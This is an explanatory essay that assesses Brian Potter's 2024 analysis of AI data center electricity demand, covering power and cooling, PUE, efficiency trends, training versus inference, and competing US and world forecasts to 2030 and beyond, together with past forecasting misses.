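# Brian Potter on forecasts of AI data center electricity demand

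## Potter's question and how a data center uses electricity

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Websites, streaming video, cloud storage and AI systems run in data centers. For years, data centers' electricity use grew far more slowly than the traffic they carried. Large AI models need much more computation than earlier software, and their arrival started a dispute over whether data centers will soon use a much larger share of the world's electricity.

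Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took up that dispute in June 2024 in an essay for the Institute for Progress, *How to Build an AI Data Center*. He found projections that data centers might use 20% of all electricity within a few years, and skeptics who expected better chips and leaner AI models to offset nearly all of the growth in demand, as efficiency gains had done before. Potter has little doubt that AI will keep making individual data centers larger and increasing the power they use. He calls aggregate demand, the electricity that all the data centers in a country or the world use together, "more difficult to predict", and expects it to land "somewhere in between" the two extremes.

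Data centers can get larger without total electricity demand rising. If one 100-megawatt site replaces ten 10-megawatt sites, total demand stays the same, but a local utility gains a customer ten times the usual size. Pictures of enormous building sites are therefore weak evidence about national demand, though people often cite them as evidence.

Potter's "somewhere in between" could mean almost anything from a modest rise to just short of a fifth of all electricity. He narrows the range a little: he thinks consumption will "rise substantially", and in support he cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that it would more than triple worldwide by 2030.

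### Potter and the Institute for Progress

Construction Physics covers the technology and economics of building, and Potter often studies an industry's history to find out what made it cheaper or why nothing did. For *Where Has Construction Automation Been Successful?* (2026), he used AI to search thousands of old trade journals for attempts to automate building work. The earliest he knows of is a plastering machine from 1853. *Technology as a Search Problem* (2026) treats invention as a search through a vast space of possible combinations of parts. He approaches data centers as a student of buildings and industrial technology rather than as an energy forecaster, so the essay is most detailed on how the buildings work and relies on other people's projections for total electricity demand.

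The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank where Potter is a fellow, supports the newsletter. It used his essay *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024) to open a series, "Compute in America: Building the Next Generation of AI Infrastructure at Home", about how to build AI data centers faster in the United States. The institute dates its version June 20, 2024, but the essay seems to have appeared in the newsletter on June 10, the date given in a July repost.

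The institute wants this infrastructure in the United States, and Potter writes in support of that goal. He warns that falling behind in AI would "seriously weaken our national security capabilities". He also calls it critical to clear the way for new transmission lines, substations and firm power, which is supply available at any hour. An advocate has some reason to favor high forecasts, because a coming surge in demand would strengthen the case for clearing obstacles. But much of Potter's policy argument rests on the individual sites, which need new lines and substations whatever happens to total demand. He also accepts several of the skeptics' points about the total.

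Potter has continued to write about data centers since then. In August 2025 he wrote about American water use and compared data centers with homes, golf courses and cotton fields. The blog post *Recommendable! What about water reuse in data centers?* (2025) excerpts that passage. He has also written an essay on wholesale electricity prices, which Masley quotes with approval in *Data centers & electricity*. His weekly reading lists cover the industry's side effects. One from April 2026, listed in the index *All articles from Construction Physics*, covers the continuing shortage of transformers. In September, Potter (2026) noted in *Reading List 09/19/2026* that steel prices had risen 25% in a year and that lead times had reached 55 weeks, "thanks to (you guessed it) data center demand". These later pieces discuss materials, water and prices, so the June 2024 essay is still the one to consult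 on total electricity use, though its numbers describe the industry as it was then.

### From the grid to the chip, and out again as heat

High-voltage transmission lines bring electricity to a substation, sometimes a new one built only for the data center. Transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear, a set of heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers, divides the current among the parts of the building and cuts off any part that develops a fault. The electricity then goes to the uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that carries the load when the grid fails until diesel generators start. From there, cables run to the racks, cabinets that each hold several dozen computers. Power supplies near the computers convert the grid's alternating current to the direct current that chips need. Older computers lost 30 to 40% of the electricity in that step, but Potter says the best modern components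 are 95% efficient.

Much of this equipment is duplicated because an interruption can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. Most large American sites fall between Tier III and Tier IV, the top two grades on the industry's reliability scale. A Tier IV site should be up 99.995% of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of outage a year. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, mentions plans for a single site serving the AI company Anthropic that include 238 emergency diesel generators.

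The electricity drives billions of tiny switches inside the chips, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. A 100-megawatt data center therefore gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, and without cooling the machines would soon overheat.

In the layout Potter describes, which was standard in 2024, the racks stand on a raised floor. Cool air rises from below into a "cold aisle", passes through the computers and flows out into a "hot aisle". The cooling system then chills the air and recirculates it. Removing one kilowatt of heat takes at least about 120 cubic feet of air a minute, so a 100-megawatt site has to move at least about 12 million. At that rate, the air warms by roughly 15 degrees Celsius as it passes through the computers. To move less air, an operator would have to let it get hotter. One operator Potter mentions chills a million-gallon tank of water at night, when electricity is cheap,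 and uses it for cooling during the day.

The newest AI data centers have racks so heavy that they stand on concrete slabs instead of raised floors, as Fortune (2026) reported, and the racks produce more heat than moving air can easily remove. Potter expected this change and thought the first step would be to pipe fluid directly to the chips. As Epoch AI describes it, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, picks up their heat, leaves the rack and passes the heat to a separate loop of water. That water then goes to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator and moves the heat outdoors. Some chillers transfer the heat to a second water loop and a cooling tower, where part of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Others blow outside air across their coils, which saves water but generally uses more electricity. In both cases, the pumps, fans and chillers use electricity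 in addition to what the computers use.

### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity. For data centers, it is usually measured in megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts) or gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). A conventional server draws a few hundred watts, so 50,000 servers at 400 watts each draw 20 megawatts. Potter puts a large site in 2024 at 100 megawatts or more, which would take about 250,000 such servers. AI servers each draw far more power, so fewer are needed to reach that total.

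Potter equates 100 megawatts with about 75,000 homes, or 1.3 kilowatts per home, which is close to an American household's average draw over the year. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, equates the 1.2 gigawatts of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with only 313,000 homes. Potter's ratio would give 900,000. The figures differ because Gillett uses each home's peak load, 3.8 kilowatts, rather than its average. Writers often compare data centers with homes, but the comparison means little unless they say whether they are using average or peak household demand.

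Energy is power multiplied by time. A site that draws 100 megawatts for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.876 terawatt-hours, and one gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. Dividing annual energy use by the hours in a year gives average power. Epoch AI does this for Seattle, which uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, and gets an average of about one gigawatt. Potter blurs the two quantities when he writes in the body of his essay that melting 150 tons of steel in an electric arc furnace takes 100 megawatts, because the power needed depends on how fast the steel melts. His footnote gives the rate as about 150 tons an hour, which at 650 kilowatt-hours a ton requires 97.5 megawatts.

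Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, measures a data center's overhead. It is the total power the data center draws divided by the power its computing equipment draws, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. If a site draws 100 megawatts in total at a PUE of 1.5, near the industry average Potter gave in 2024, the computers get 67 megawatts and everything else takes 33. At 1.1, the figure he gave for Google, the computers get 91. PUE doesn't measure how efficiently the computers use their electricity. The ratio stays the same if a chip does twice as much work on the same power, or if a program wastes it.

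These definitions matter because forecasters publish in both units. The Belfer Center at Harvard cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that American data centers, which used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports a research firm's forecast of 194 gigawatts by 2035. Even apart from the different years, readers can't compare the two forecasts without knowing how much of their capacity the data centers will use. If they draw 194 gigawatts at every hour, they will use about 1,700 terawatt-hours a year, but if 194 gigawatts is their capacity and they use half of it on average, they will use about 850.

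Data centers' electricity use depends heavily on how much of their capacity they use on average. If they had 74 gigawatts of capacity in 2028, they would use 325 terawatt-hours that year at 50% of capacity, matching the bottom of the laboratory's range, and would reach the top of the range at 90%.

In practice, data centers run below capacity because builders reserve power for computers that have not arrived yet, and operators leave room for peaks and for hot afternoons, when the chillers work hardest. Potter points out that data centers are difficult for a utility to serve because their demand is "more or less constant", but a steady load can still be well below the contracted amount. Gigawatt figures are also ambiguous because some count only the computing equipment and others count the whole building. At a PUE of 1.5, the whole-building figure is 50% higher.

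### Training a model and running it

AI companies use data centers to train models and to run them. Training means adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well on an enormous body of text and other data. Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished model to answer requests.

Training a model takes a huge amount of computation before anyone uses it. Potter cites an estimate of 21 billion petaFLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, where a petaFLOP is 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which together could perform about 7.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. At that full rated speed, training would take 32 days, but it takes longer in practice because chips rarely sustain that speed. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, so companies prefer to link them in one large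 cluster, which places a large demand on the grid at a single location.

Running a model takes little computation per request, but requests continue for as long as the model is in service, and the total computation grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. The work is easy to divide among many sites. For chatbots, those sites hardly need to be near big cities, where older data centers clustered to keep delays short. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, by Epoch AI's estimate, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Companies can therefore put much of this work, too, wherever they find electricity.

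Potter mentions both training and running models but does not forecast them separately, which leaves a gap in his argument about aggregate demand. One of his main reasons to expect growth is that leading models become four to seven times as computationally intensive every year. That trend is for training, and Epoch AI estimated that training computation grew about five times a year. The electricity used to run models depends on how many people use them and for what, so it cannot be determined from a growth rate for training.

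## Why efficiency once held electricity use down, and whether it still can

Three quantities, multiplied together, give the electricity that data centers use:

electricity use = computing done × energy per unit of computing × PUE

The middle term is the electricity the computers need per unit of computing, and PUE adds cooling and other overhead. If computing doubles while the energy per unit halves, electricity use stays the same. Skeptics of an AI power surge expect efficiency to offset growing demand in roughly this way. Better software can also reduce the first term, the amount of computing. A leaner model answers the same question with fewer operations, so total computing falls unless people respond by asking more questions.

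### The flat years

American data centers doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2007, according to *How to Build an AI Data Center*, and then held it level for about ten years while worldwide internet traffic grew more than 20-fold. Potter also reports that between 2015 and 2022, data center workloads worldwide rose 340% and internet traffic 600%, but data center energy use rose only 20 to 70%. That range is wide because the 2022 total is uncertain. The table behind these figures, which BMann Consulting's *Article* reproduces, lists 200 terawatt-hours in 2015 and 240 to 340 in 2022.

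The best-known study of the period, *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by the engineer Eric Masanet and colleagues, estimated that the world's data centers used 205 terawatt-hours in 2018. That was only 6% more than in 2010, although computing had grown by 550%, as Axios' *Study* (2020) reported. "Computing" here means compute instances, a measure of the applications that the world's servers host, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). This measure counts jobs rather than arithmetic operations, and a job in 2018 may have needed more operations than one in 2010.

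Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the flat period ended earlier than people tend to assume. Use was about 200 terawatt-hours in 2015 and 205 in 2018, so nearly all the growth up to 2022 came after 2018, before chatbots could have had much effect. But the two sets of estimates use different methods, so they may not be directly comparable.

### How much of it was lower overhead?

In 2007, the average PUE of large data centers was around 2.5. By 2024 it had fallen to a little over 1.5, and Meta's sites averaged 1.09. Operators lowered it by installing backup power systems that waste less, separating hot air from cold, and letting the buildings run warmer. Potter also describes savings inside the computers. Power supplies improved, idle machines, which had drawn nearly as much power as busy ones, began to draw less, and smaller transistors needed less electricity for each operation.

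When he turns to the future, however, Potter attributes flat consumption mostly to lower overhead. He writes that it was "largely due to increasing PUE", by which he must mean falling PUE. His own numbers don't support this. A fall in PUE from 2.5 to 1.5 saves 40% of the electricity for a given amount of computing. But if workloads rose 340% while energy rose 20 to 70%, the energy per workload fell by 61 to 73%. Even if the whole improvement in PUE had happened between 2015 and 2022, the computers' own energy per workload would still have had to fall by 36 to 55%. The PUE decline is measured from 2007, so some of it almost certainly came before 2015, which would mean the computers' own efficiency improved even more.

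The 2010 to 2018 figures support this too. Data centers hosted about 6.1 times as many applications per unit of electricity in 2018 as in 2010. The full fall in PUE would account for a factor of 1.67, which leaves a factor of 3.7 for everything else. Masanet told Axios that more efficient computing equipment was one of the three causes. A National Academies summary of expert talks credits better PUE, cloud computing and virtualization, which is software that lets one physical server do the jobs of several. Virtualization saved a lot of electricity because older servers drew almost full power even when idle, so moving the work of ten lightly used machines onto two busy ones eliminated most of the waste.

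Potter argues that the old savings have mostly run out. He is right about overhead, since cutting a site's PUE from 1.5 to 1.1 saves 27% of its electricity, but going from 1.1 to a perfect 1.0 saves only 9%. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), puts the best large sites at about 1.1 to 1.2 and older ones at 1.5 to 1.7, and notes that a building's design largely fixes its PUE for good. The average can therefore still fall as new buildings replace old ones. If it fell from 1.5 to 1.1, the saving would offset about two years of growth at the 17% rate the IEA reports for 2025.

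If most of the savings came from the computers, though, the fact that savings from cutting overhead have run out is a weaker reason to expect a surge than Potter suggests. Some of the savings inside the computers were also one-off. Raising a power supply's efficiency from 60 or 70% to 95% cuts its electricity use by 26 to 37%, but leaves little room for further gains. Virtualization can't fill idle time on a server that is already busy. Chips and software can keep improving, and the skeptics' case depends on those improvements.

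### Potter's replies to the skeptics

The skeptics in Potter's essay think efficiency can keep up. They cite Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized AI computer that was new in 2024, AI models that need less computation, and chips that might one day compute with light or superconducting circuits. Potter agrees that chips and models will improve and that simply extrapolating from today's power needs is a mistake, but he doubts the improvements will be large enough or come soon enough.

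Potter dismisses Nvidia's claim of a 25-fold efficiency gain as a marketing number and expects far less in practice, though he doesn't give a figure. His doubt looks reasonable given the record since then. According to the IEA, leading AI chips improved their performance per watt by roughly 30 to 40% a year between 2016 and 2025, and the gains are gradually slowing. At that pace, a 25-fold improvement takes about ten to twelve years. A single chip generation can beat the average, and some kinds of task can gain much more than others, but dividing future demand by 25 would badly underestimate it.

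Potter also points out that many projections of power demand, including those the hyperscalers use internally, already assume more efficient equipment. Lowering such a projection to account for better chips counts the same savings twice. The IEA, for instance, projects rising demand even after including large efficiency gains. Potter is right about the double counting, but a forecaster can assume too little improvement as easily as too much.

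He thought photonic and superconducting chips were too far off to help for several years. Two and a half years later, manufacturers have begun producing network switches for AI data centers with built-in optical links. These links carry data between racks using less energy than electrical signals, though the chips they connect still compute with electricity. The IEA expects similar links between chips from around 2027 or 2028. Moving data takes up a growing share of an AI system's energy, so this could help, but the IEA calls the effect across all data centers uncertain.

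Potter's last reply is that demand for more computation could easily offset any electricity that more efficient chips save. He supports this by comparing two growth rates.

### Traffic, training and the speed of chips

Potter writes that internet traffic took roughly ten years to grow 20-fold, while the computation used to train leading AI models grows four- to sevenfold every year. The traffic growth works out to a factor of 1.35 a year. Potter says the energy efficiency of computation doubled about every 1.5 years from 1970 to 2020, which is a factor of 1.59 a year. At that rate of improvement, electricity use would have fallen by about 15% a year if computing had grown only as fast as internet traffic. With the same efficiency gains, the electricity used to train leading AI models would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 4.4 every year.

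The 1.59 figure is too high for recent decades. It is a fifty-year average, so it may not reflect a slowdown, and every later measure is lower.

| What grew | Period | Factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per unit of energy, long-run average | 1970–2020 | 1.59 | *How to Build an AI Data Center* |
| Applications hosted per unit of data center electricity | 2010–2018 | 1.25 | calculated from Masanet and colleagues |
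| Workloads per unit of data center electricity | 2015–2022 | 1.15–1.20 | calculated from *How to Build an AI Data Center* |
| Performance per watt of leading AI chips | 2016–2025 | 1.3–1.4 | IEA |

The two middle rows cover whole fleets, including old machines, and count jobs rather than operations, so they don't show how fast new chips improved. The bottom row is a cleaner comparison and corresponds to efficiency doubling every 2.1 to 2.6 years. If energy per workload had halved every 1.5 years from 2015 to 2022, matching the long-run figure, it would have fallen about 25-fold. Even with workloads up 340%, the world's data centers would then have used over 80% less electricity, but they used more. With the slower rate for AI chips, training growth outpaces efficiency gains by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4 a year, which makes Potter's comparison look even stronger.

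But Potter's growth rate is for training, which is only one part of aggregate demand. Training a model with 100 megawatts for 100 days would take 0.24 terawatt-hours, or 0.05% of the 485 terawatt-hours that all data centers used in 2025. If the next year's run took 4.4 times as much electricity, data centers' total use would rise by less than 0.2%. Five years of growth at 2.5 times a year would bring the run to about 24 terawatt-hours, or 5% of the 2025 total. If all data centers grew at that rate, however, they would need more than the world's entire electricity supply in under five years.

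A company can also enlarge its biggest training run by taking chips from smaller projects, which doesn't increase its total electricity use. The IEA judges that the balance of AI's energy use has already shifted "decisively" from training models to running them. Potter's growth rate is good evidence that the largest clusters will need more power, but for total demand it shows only that one component can grow faster than chips improve.

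Even that component may be growing more slowly than he thought. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on the company's model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. That is less than five times the estimate Potter cites for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Growth of four- to sevenfold a year for three years would have meant 64 to 343 times as much. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

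Because the disclosure says "most," Anthropic's largest models could have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations without contradicting it, as the commenter Vladimir_Nesov noted in the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Potter's trend is about the largest models, so the disclosure doesn't refute it. But it does show that a company can push the frontier forward with much less training computation than the trend suggests. Running the models may offset some of that saving. On Anthropic's capability index, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, although GPT-4.5 did better in the first stage of training. o3 is a reasoning model, which works through long intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps take electricity every time someone uses the model.

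### Cheaper AI and total use

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen rapidly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate a 13-fold fall each year across tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an AI system could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents a question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

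A fall in price doesn't necessarily mean a fall in electricity use, because a company can cut prices by accepting a lower margin or a loss. Roodman and Bye suggest that part of the early drop in price comes from competition ending a brief premium on new abilities. But energy per task has also fallen, by at least tenfold a year according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Google reported a 33-fold reduction for a typical Gemini prompt in the year to May 2025. Chips improve by only 30 to 40% a year, so most of that reduction must have come from better models and from running them better, for example by handling many requests together.

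These are far larger gains than data centers made in the flat years, and electricity use rose anyway. In 2025, consumption by all data centers grew 17% and by AI-focused ones 50%. If energy per task fell tenfold at sites whose electricity use grew by half, the sites must have done about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the old kind. (This is a rough figure, since those sites also train models.)

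Ordinary chat can't account for much of data centers' electricity use. The IEA works through an example with 10 billion queries a day, about four times the number ChatGPT handled in mid-2025. At a generous one watt-hour each, they would use about 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, less than 1% of what data centers use, so making chat more efficient would hardly change the total. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, can use far more. The IEA's indicative figures for the AI chips alone are 0.05 watt-hours for a short text from a medium-sized model and 50 for a moderate task by a reasoning agent. Ten billion such agent tasks a day would use over 180 terawatt-hours a year. Nobody has reported usage on that scale, and AI companies haven't published how they divide their capacity between chat, agents, video and training. Still, if people move from short text queries to agent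 tasks, the thousandfold increase in energy per task can cancel several years of efficiency gains.

In what economists call the Jevons paradox, using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper to use, which attracts so much new use that total consumption rises. The IEA thinks this is happening with AI, and some spending data fits that view. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that businesses in a panel run by the financial software company Ramp increased their use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, 11.1-fold while their spending on them rose 4.7-fold. By those figures, the average price per token fell by 58%, although Tunguz gives 43%; either way, use grew much faster than the price fell.

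The lower price does not explain all of that growth. Models also became more capable, and a company that starts using agents because they can finally write good software might well have paid last year's price for them. If so, demand would have risen strongly even without the efficiency gains. Cheaper computing also does not always raise electricity use by much. Computing became much cheaper between 2010 and 2018 too, but the 550% growth in its use was spread over eight years, and efficiency almost kept up.

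## Competing forecasts and the record of past overestimates

Potter gives no numerical forecast of his own for total electricity use, so his middle position depends on the projections above and below it and on the SemiAnalysis projection he cites in support.

### The projections Potter weighs

In *How to Build an AI Data Center*, Potter doesn't say who projected that data centers might soon use 20% of all electricity, or whether the projection was for the United States or the world. Based on current projections for 2030, 20% of American electricity would be about 1,100 terawatt-hours, while 20% of the world's would be more than 6,000.

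A close match appeared the same month as Potter's essay. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner projected that by about 2030 a training cluster could need 100 gigawatts, more than 20% of American electricity production. Running all year, such a cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours, about 21% of the roughly 4,100 the country used in 2024. But this projection covers one cluster rather than all data centers, and Potter may have had someone else's forecast in mind. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, complained that alarmists were also recycling an old worst case in which data centers worldwide would use 7,933 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 24% of the world's electricity.

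Potter's essay cites skeptics but gives no number for their view. The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, at least 43% more than the 240 to 340 they used in 2022. If efficiency had offset nearly all the growth in computing since 2022, their electricity use would have stayed roughly the same. Changes in how analysts count may explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

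Potter relies on a projection from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues expected data centers to reach 4.5% of global electricity use by 2030. He reports it once as a tripling to "3 to 4.5%" and once as more than a tripling, to 4.5%, which are slightly different forecasts. He puts the 2022 share at 1 to 1.3%, so tripling it would give 3 to 3.9%, and reaching 4.5% would require multiplying it by 3.5 to 4.5. Consumption in terawatt-hours would have to grow by an even larger factor, because global electricity use is growing too.

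Potter lists the inputs as current and projected AI chip orders, technology companies' spending plans, existing data center consumption, and PUE. Orders show roughly how many chips will arrive over the next year or two, and spending plans help extend the estimate beyond that. Forecasters add the new chips' consumption to existing consumption and use PUE to account for overhead.

Patel and colleagues give the example of 20,480 Nvidia chips. Each chip needs 1,389 watts, including its share of the servers and networking, for a total of 28.4 megawatts. The computers draw 80% of that on average, and a PUE of 1.25 brings the building's total back to 28.4 megawatts, or about 0.25 terawatt-hours a year. Their firm adds up such estimates across all types of AI chip and compares the result with its database of more than 3,500 North American data centers to see whether they will have room for the chips.

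### Three ways to make a forecast

The simplest way to forecast demand is to extend a trend. American data centers used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Releases New Report Evaluating Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers*. Use grew 13% a year over that period, and seven more years at that rate would bring it to about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030. But the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, notes that data centers' share of American electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. That is about 30% a year, which would bring use to about 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2030. The two forecasts differ only in their starting year. The 24% worst case came from a similar exercise, which multiplied expected internet traffic by estimated electricity use per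 unit of traffic.

Other forecasters count equipment. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the US government research center Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, starts with the servers and AI chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship. It assumes that an AI server stays in use for five years. The researchers multiply the resulting number of machines running in a given year by the average power each one draws, which depends on its rated maximum, how busy it is and how much it draws when idle. They then add storage and networking, and adjust for PUE.

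Counting equipment works well for machines that already exist. Beyond the six months to two years that orders cover, shipment figures are forecasts, and they change a lot. The market research firm IDC has cut its forecast of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half while raising its revenue forecast, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. A forecaster who used the lower count with the old power draw per chip would have greatly underestimated electricity use.

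How heavily servers are used matters even more. When Smith and colleagues raised the idle power and the utilization of servers that run AI models from 20% to 30%, their estimate for 2030 rose by 21%. Cutting the chips' lifetime from five years to four lowered it by only 9%. For lack of better data, they also count every custom AI chip in the world as being in the United States, although Google rents out some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. They don't model a shortage of grid power, so a chip stored in a warehouse for lack of electricity would count as running.

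The third method is to count announced projects. This can inflate the total because developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). If a company wants one 500-megawatt data center and files interconnection requests (applications to connect to the grid) with four utilities, the requests add up to 2,000 megawatts. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* also finds that interconnection requests overstate demand when compared with hardware shipments.

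Even a project with only one application may open late or not at all. Historically, about 72% of data centers due to open within four quarters have opened on time. Goldman Sachs assumes that about 60% will do so over the coming year and 50% over two years. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power industry research group, varies the share of projects it assumes will be built. Its lowest scenario includes most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

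Few data center projects have been canceled outright. The research firm BloombergNEF knew of 20 cancellations in roughly the first half of 2026, while far more projects were still moving ahead, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*. More cancellations may follow, since companies that have never built a data center announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects. Those 52 account for 87 gigawatts.

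Project counts can also be too low, because they leave out projects that developers haven't announced yet. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reports that the list of announced American projects grew by 101 gigawatts between December 2025 and July 2026. A raw count will therefore tend to be too high for the next two years and may be too low for ten years from now.

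### Misses in both directions

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could take half of the grid's output within a decade. Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley, checked the calculation with colleagues and found that it overstated the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, which put the true share near 1%. Because Huber and Mills started from an inflated figure, their forecast would have been far too high even with the correct growth rate.

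The US Environmental Protection Agency had a much better starting figure in 2007, when it told Congress that data centers had used about 61 terawatt-hours in 2006. It expected them to use more than 100 terawatt-hours by 2011 if current trends continued. Its report also included scenarios in which stronger efficiency measures limited the growth in use or reversed it. The growth scenarios were too high, partly because of efficiency improvements and partly because of the recession. The laboratory's current estimate for 2014, 58 terawatt-hours, is slightly below the agency's for 2006, although the two used different methods.

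Potter mentions the flat decade but none of these failed forecasts. They would have helped his skeptics' case, since informed people had expected a surge before and it didn't happen.

The laboratory's 2016 report is now the standard example of the opposite error. *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an annotated comparison of its studies, says the report "famously predicted" flat demand. The report forecast about 73 terawatt-hours for 2020, the last year it covered. At Koomey's share of about 2%, use that year would have been a little under 80, so the forecast was close. The laboratory has since lowered its estimate for 2014 from 70 to 58, however, so the report did underestimate growth. Use then more than doubled in the three years after 2020, so anyone who extended the flat forecast into those years was badly wrong.

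Recent forecasts have mostly risen. BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data center capacity in 2035 from about 78 gigawatts in April 2025 to 106 that December and 194 in July 2026, according to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James 2026). EPRI raised its 2030 forecast by 55 to 65%, according to Rhodium Group. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) raised its forecast of total American electricity use in 2050 by about 1,125 terawatt-hours between its 2023 and 2025 editions, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Shouldering the load*.

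Two data center forecasts for 2025 appear to have been too low. This is better evidence of forecasting error than a revised forecast for 2035, which nobody can check yet. Utility Dive reports that the United States ended 2025 with 47 gigawatts of data center capacity, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast. 451 Research, part of S&P Global, had expected data centers to need 58 gigawatts of grid power that year and now puts the figure at 64.4 gigawatts, including cryptocurrency mining.

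### Forecasts and measured use as of late 2026

| Publisher | Date | Region | Forecast | Target year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2026 | World | 950 TWh | 2030 | Equipment model, with supply bottlenecks |
| Berkeley Lab (Smith and colleagues) | June 2026 | US | 649 TWh (range 521–843) | 2030 | Equipment shipped |
| EPRI | 2026 | US | About 390–800 TWh | 2030 | Announced projects, three scenarios |
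| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US | 118 GW of capacity | 2030 | Announced projects |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | US | 194 GW of capacity | 2035 | Announced projects |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | US | 66 GW of demand | 2027 | Construction schedules, discounted for delays |
| EIA | 2026 | US | 446–818 TWh, servers only | 2050 | Range of scenarios for servers |

The EIA range comes from Construction Owners' *Data center power demand could triple share of commercial electricity use*. For comparison, these are the laboratory's estimates of how much electricity American data centers have used. Even these historical figures come from a model, because nobody meters every data center.

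| Year | US data center use (TWh) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 58 | Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* |
| 2018 | 76 | Shehabi and colleagues |
| 2023 | 176 | Shehabi and colleagues |
| 2024 | 192 | Smith and colleagues |

Smith and colleagues also revised the earlier years down slightly, so growth in 2024 was somewhat faster than the 9% the table suggests.

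Some of the forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they measure the same year's demand in different ways. The laboratory's 649 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 74 gigawatts. Data centers with BloombergNEF's 118 gigawatts of capacity would draw that much if they used 63% of it on average. At the 70% that Goldman Sachs assumes, they would use 724 terawatt-hours, still well within the laboratory's range. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half of the grid connection capacity they request, so 649 terawatt-hours would correspond to 148 gigawatts of requested connections.

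The gap between the laboratory and the IEA is harder to explain. In early 2025, the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, a third less than the laboratory now projects using a broadly similar method. The IEA's worldwide projection for 2030 has barely changed since, from 945 terawatt-hours in *Energy demand from AI* to 950 a year later. If that figure and the laboratory's 649 for the United States were both right, the country would account for 68% of the world's data center electricity use in 2030, up from about 46% in 2024. That is possible, but it would leave very little growth for other countries. More likely, the IEA's projection is too low or the laboratory's is too high.

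Forecasts of data centers' share of demand are also hard to compare, because the share depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. Fortune (2026) reports that data centers accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, and that the IEA expects the same through 2030. Smith and colleagues forecast higher data center electricity demand than the IEA does, but attribute only a third of the growth to data centers, because they use a grid reliability forecast in which all other demand rises 24% by 2030. If other demand didn't grow, their 11.8% share for data centers would be about 14%.

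### Potter's middle position so far

The SemiAnalysis forecast that data centers will use 4.5% of the world's electricity in 2030 looks too high. Under the IEA's outlook for total demand, that share would be about 1,400 terawatt-hours. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so their use would have to grow by 24% a year, compared with 17% in 2025. Five more years at 17% would bring them to about 1,060 terawatt-hours, or 3.4%. The IEA expects slower growth and a share of around 3%, because shortages of chips and electrical equipment make a faster rise less likely before 2030.

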